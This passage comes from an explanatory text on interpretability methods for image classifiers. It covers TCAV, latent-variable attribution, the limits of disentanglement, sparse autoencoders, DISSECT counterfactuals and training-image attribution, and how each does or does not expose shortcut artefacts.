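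Automated searches also need to be tested on classifiers that use a known factor, and researchers can be wrong about which factor a classifier uses. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) trained control classifiers to detect one chosen concept each, then checked whether a counterfactual method could recover it. In a first attempt, a control had also learned other concepts that tended to occur with the chosen one. The counterfactual method detected those other concepts and so appeared to fail, while TCAV passed because its example images had the same overlap between concepts. With better-matched controls, the counterfactual method recovered the chosen concept in all 16 classifiers of one set, and TCAV recovered it in 11.

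## Which explanations can name the factor itself?

An attribution map contains at most the gradients of the output, so an explanation that names colour also needs information about how the image, or the network's internal state, changes with colour. Researchers have obtained this information from labelled examples of a concept, variables learned by a second network, and generated images. Another approach still uses an attribution map but draws it on the training images, where an artefact may be visible even if the test image doesn't contain it.

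### Concept scores

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), the concept explanation used in several of the experiments above. It works as follows:

1. The user collects images that show a concept, such as red objects, and a set of random images.
2. The network processes both sets, and the software records the activations a of one layer.
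3. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations. The vector v perpendicular to its boundary is the concept's direction.
4. For each image x of a class, the software calculates how the class score h changes when the activations move slightly in that direction: S(x) = ∇h(a) · v.
5. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is positive.

The vector v supplies the half of the chain-rule formula that a map lacks, but for activations instead of pixels. Even a random set of images yields a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random images. They keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

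Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption at the bottom. They trained four networks on versions of the data that differed in how often a random word replaced the correct caption. To find out what each network relied on, they measured its accuracy on photographs without captions. All four networks relied mainly on the picture to recognise cabs. For cucumbers, networks trained with less reliable captions relied more on the picture. The TCAV scores followed both patterns.

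Fifty people then looked at Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad maps for two of the networks and rated the importance of the picture and the caption. Their ratings put the two in the correct order only 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. This is a poor result because the caption and the object occupy different pixels, so the maps could have shown which mattered more by location alone. However, the correct order is only approximate, because a network that is highly accurate without captions may still use them when they are present.

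TCAV can name colour, but only if the user thinks to test it, and the score depends on what else the example images have in common. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) examined this by training networks to detect striped triangles in Elements, a synthetic dataset of small objects with known colours, shapes and textures. When colours and shapes varied independently, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers. When triangles were the only red shapes, "red" also scored high, because its direction in the network had become similar to that of "triangle".

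Nicolson and colleagues consider it unlikely that the network used red, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles. This shows that the network didn't need red, but it could still have given red triangles a slightly higher score.

The similarity between the directions can easily produce a false result because TCAV uses only the sign of S(x). Suppose a layer has two activations, one for triangles and one for red, and the class score depends only on the first, so ∇h = (1, 0). If the learned direction for red is (0.1, 0.995), S(x) is 0.1 for every image. The TCAV score for red is then 1, the same as for triangles, although the red activation has no effect on the class score. Reporting the average size of S(x), an option Kim and colleagues mention, would reveal the difference.

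The choice of layer can also reverse the answer. For a network that detects plain red squares, one layer suggested that the presence of a cross raised the class score and the next layer suggested that it lowered it. Linear classifiers could identify shapes with over 93% accuracy in every layer, so neither result came from a badly learned concept. Nicolson and colleagues measured agreement across layers as

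consistency = | 2 · (p − 0.5) |

where p is the share of layers whose TCAV score is above the average for random directions. A value of 0.5 means that a quarter of the layers contradict the rest. For 23% of the combinations of concept and class in Elements, and 14% of those in ImageNet, the value was 0.5 or lower. They recommend testing several layers and comparing the directions of related concepts before trusting a score.

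### Attribution to learned variables

An autoencoder, the kind of network that Brocki and Chung used to compress faces, can propose variables without a user having to name them. If a classifier works only from the numbers that the encoder produces, called latent variables, attribution methods can score ten of these instead of thousands of pixels. Klein, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Explainability of Disentangled Representations using Multipath-Attribution Mappings*, combine three attributions:

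- from the image to the prediction, which is an ordinary attribution map
- from the latent variables to the prediction, which shows which variables matter
- from the image to each latent variable, which shows where in the image the variable gets its value

To find out what a variable stands for, the user changes it step by step and looks at the decoded images. In ordinary handwritten digits, for example, one variable controlled the thickness of the strokes and another the tilt. The user can check this interpretation against the third attribution, whose map for the thickness variable marked the strokes positively and the empty space around them negatively.

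Klein and colleagues tested the method on three digits, each with its own hue. The ordinary map couldn't separate hue from shape. Nearly all of the attribution to latent variables went to one, z_7, and Klein and colleagues concluded that the classifier relied entirely on hue. But they also report that z_7 had captured the digit together with its hue, because the two never varied separately. The score for z_7 could therefore be high even if the classifier used shape.

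The better evidence came from test images in which digit and hue were no longer linked. Classifiers trained on data with some exceptions to the link were more accurate on these images, and their attributions were also spread over more latent variables.

In a second experiment, on retina scans, the suspected artefact was blank trimming at the edge of the image. Scans from the same patient often have similar trimming, so a network could use it to recognise patients instead of disease. An ordinary attribution map for a healthy retina marked the top and bottom of the image, which made the trimming look important. The decoded images showed the trimming mainly in z_5 and less in z_1. The classifier relied most on two other variables, which controlled the brightness and curvature of a layer of the retina. Klein and colleagues concluded that the map was misleading and that the classifier didn't use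 the trimming.

That conclusion depends on the artefact affecting only its own latent variables, which wasn't always the case. In a scan with a large trimmed area, the trimming affected the latent variables more broadly and was harder to recognise in any one of them. A classifier could then respond to the trimming through a variable that the user has named "curvature". Cropping out the trimming or adding it, then measuring the change in output, would test this more directly.

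The latent variables miss some artefacts. In chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients, the encoder didn't capture small printed marks that were a known shortcut. The method also explains a new classifier, which is often weaker. With labels for about 2% of the retina scans, this classifier reached a balanced accuracy (the average accuracy over the classes) of 55% to 60%, depending on how strongly training pushed the variables apart. The same encoder reached 83% when it could adapt to the task.

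### Why learned variables need not match the factors

The mixing of digit and hue came from the data, but a model may mix factors in its variables even when they are perfectly independent in the data. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) proves that learning the true factors from images alone is impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data. For any set of two or more independent factors, infinitely many other sets of independent variables produce exactly the same images, with each variable mixing all the factors.

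Suppose colour c and size s are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Define two new variables:

u_1 = (c + s)/√2

u_2 = (c − s)/√2

u_1 and u_2 are also independent and have the same distribution as c and s. A decoder that first converts u_1 and u_2 back into c and s generates the same images equally often, so an algorithm given only images has no basis for choosing one pair over the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that even infinite data would not help.

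The choice of variables changes the explanation. If a classifier outputs c, its output in the new variables is (u_1 + u_2)/√2, so its gradient with respect to each is about 0.71. Attribution would correctly assign both variables equal importance, and a user who varied either one would see colour and size change together. The user could not tell from this explanation that the classifier ignores size.

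The theorem covers arbitrary data, so it doesn't rule out success in practice. The *Commentary* points out that real images have structure that can favour the true factors, and that a suitable model may use it. However, it is hard to know whether a model has done so.

A little extra information can also solve the problem. *DISSECT* (Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues, 2021) cites later findings that knowing how many factors differ between images, or having labels for a small part of the data, can be enough. In the example, if two images differ only in colour, by 1, then c changes by 1 and s stays the same, but u_1 and u_2 both change by 0.71. Knowing that only one factor changed therefore rules out u_1 and u_2.

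### Separating digit from colour

Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, use image pairs in this way, and they explain an existing network instead of building a new one. They take the activations z of one layer and train an invertible network T to translate them into separate blocks:

T(z) = (residual, digit, colour)

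The colour block is trained on pairs of images that share a colour. Training makes the two images' colour blocks similar and treats their other blocks as unrelated. The residual block holds whatever the named concepts leave out. Because T is invertible, it loses no information, so one can intervene on a single factor inside the network by changing the colour block, translating the result back into activations, and running the rest of the original network on them.

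Esser and colleagues applied it to a classifier that recognised randomly coloured handwritten digits with about 97% accuracy. The predictions changed readily when they varied the digit block but hardly changed when they varied the colour block. Unlike an attribution map, this test can support the claim that the classifier nearly ignores colour.

Random colours can't help to identify a digit, so near-invariance was expected. A classifier trained to depend on colour would have been a useful second test. The method also needs pairs for every concept of interest, and any factor that nobody thought of ends up in the residual block. To reduce the work, Esser and colleagues let users draw two sketches that differ in one respect, such as roundness, and transfer the style of each sketch to the training images. They found that a ResNet-50 trained on animal faces responded to roundness but not to whether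 the image was grey.

### Sparse features

Sparse autoencoders look for concept directions without pairs or labels. They approximate a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

a ≈ b + Σ_j z_j d_j

Here b is a constant vector, each d_j is a learned direction, and most of the strengths z_j are zero for any given image. Limiting the number of active directions is the kind of assumption the impossibility theorem requires. It favours some solutions over others, but it doesn't guarantee that each direction matches one visual factor.

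People usually name a direction by looking at the images that activate it most. In *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), the top images for one direction showed birds with white throats and black eyes. But birds that share a white throat may also share a shape, a pose or a background. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) therefore treats the directions as hypotheses to test by intervention. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that changing the directions could steer an image generator's output, which is stronger evidence of what a direction represents than similar-looking images.

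Labelled factors allow a more objective check. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) examines a vision-language model that looks for construction workers in danger of being struck by machinery. The paper trains sparse autoencoders with 32 active features per activation at five points in the model. It ranks the features by how well they predict labels for a worker, an excavator and the relation between the two, then evaluates them on separate data. This tests whether a single feature carries a known factor. But a feature can predict "excavator" perfectly without affecting the model's answer, so it is also necessary to switch the feature off and see whether the answer changes.

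The standard tests of whether sparse features isolate a factor can be unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six tests used for language models. One starts with a classifier that has learned a false association, such as that all doctors are men. It removes the sparse features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Chanin applied this test to artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. When the test removed many features at once, autoencoders that had recovered the true features more accurately tended to score worse. On a real language model, scores could also fall as the autoencoder trained longer. The audit didn't cover images, but a visual version of the test would need the same check before a good score could count as evidence that a feature represents colour.

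### Changing one factor at a time

DISSECT, the method of Ghandeharioun and colleagues, generates several counterfactuals for the same image, each meant to change a different factor. Its generator G produces

x′ = G(x, α, k)

where α is the output the classifier should give for the new image x′, and k selects one of K kinds of change. Training rewards the generator when the classifier's output is close to α, when x′ looks realistic, and when reversing the change restores the original image. A further network sees x and x′ and has to guess k. The generator loses reward if two kinds of change look alike, so it has an incentive to find different ways of changing the classifier's output. Nobody has to label or name the factors in advance.

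The first test used the rendered scenes of Shapes3D. The classifier had to answer yes if the object was red or the floor was cyan. With K = 2, DISSECT found both: one kind of change turned the floor cyan and the other turned the object red. EPE-mod, a similar method without the guessing network, found the same factor twice. Two further tests used artificial skin lesions and photographs of faces. In each test, a separate network learned to identify which kind of change had produced an image:

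| Data | Changes that DISSECT found | Correctly identified, DISSECT | Correctly identified, EPE-mod |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered scenes | Cyan floor, red object | 100% | 30% |
| Skin lesions | Asymmetry, jagged borders, uneven colour, surgical markings | 75% | 1% |
| Faces | Blond hair, a fringe | 96% | 15% |

In the face data, Ghandeharioun and colleagues selected the training images so that every smiling person had blond hair or a fringe and nobody else had either. A heatmap might have marked the hair for both biases, but DISSECT separated hair colour from hairstyle. The lesion result matters for the same reason, because border, shape and colour are all properties of the same lesion.

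It is less certain that the classifier used the surgical markings. They appeared more often on melanomas, so a generator that learned to produce realistic melanomas could add them even if the classifier ignored them. Adding only the markings to an image of a harmless lesion and measuring the classifier's output would show whether the classifier used them.

A distinct change can also involve more than one factor. If one kind of change altered the floor and another altered both the floor and the object, the guessing network could still tell them apart. Ghandeharioun and colleagues observed something similar when they started with scenes containing both a red object and a cyan floor. Reversing the answer then required changing both colours, and DISSECT produced different combinations of colours. Distinctness doesn't establish that a change matters, either. One autoencoder in the comparison also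 scored 100% for distinct changes on the rendered scenes, but its changes failed to move the classifier's output as intended.

The user still chooses K and has to name each change by looking at it. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that DISSECT may miss some biases and produce changes without a clear meaning. They didn't test whether people name the changes correctly. People may make mistakes, since some viewers in the experiment with abstract animals mistook slight side effects for relevant factors.

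### Tracing an artefact to the training images

All of these methods start from the image or class to be explained. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* asks instead which parts of which training images influenced a prediction. It first measures the similarity between a training image and a test image from the network's point of view:

S = cos( ∇_θ L_train, ∇_θ L_test )

Here θ denotes the network's weights, and L_train and L_test are its errors on the two images. If S is positive, adjusting the weights to reduce the error on the training image also tends to reduce the error on the test image. The method then takes the gradient of S with respect to the training image's pixels and displays it as a map.

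The paper tested this on a network that distinguishes sheep from cows. The training images of sheep had a red square in the bottom right corner, but the test images didn't. The network often mistook test sheep for cows. For one such mistake, Grad-CAM marked the sheep, since the missing square had no pixels to highlight. The most influential training images showed sheep with the square, and their maps marked the square.

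This is an advantage when the problem is something missing. In the X-ray experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, ranking training images by influence exposed an artefact only when the user started from an image that contained it. The sheep example suggests that this limit isn't universal, but it is only one case in an easy setting. The researchers had put the square on the sheep images as a group, so anyone browsing the training data would have noticed it without any ranking.

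A larger experiment used small photographs of dogs, ships and cars, and varied the share of dog training images with a coloured patch from 0% to 100%. As the share rose, networks more often classified ships with a patch as dogs, and more of the highest-scoring pixels in influential training images fell inside the patch. The maps therefore tracked the networks' reliance on the patch, which the researchers had measured separately.

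Another test checked whether the marked pixels influence learning. The network took one more training step on a training image with only its highest-scoring 20% of pixels kept, and its error on the test image fell by an average of 0.08. With a random 20% of the pixels, the error rose by 0.08. The highest-scoring pixels remained clearly better than random ones when up to 60% of the pixels were kept.

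The output is still a pixel map. For the sheep classifier, it shows that the corner of the training images mattered, but not whether the network learned to respond to red, to a square, or to any sharp edge in that position. To find out, someone would have to add squares of other colours and red patches of other shapes to test images and compare the predictions.
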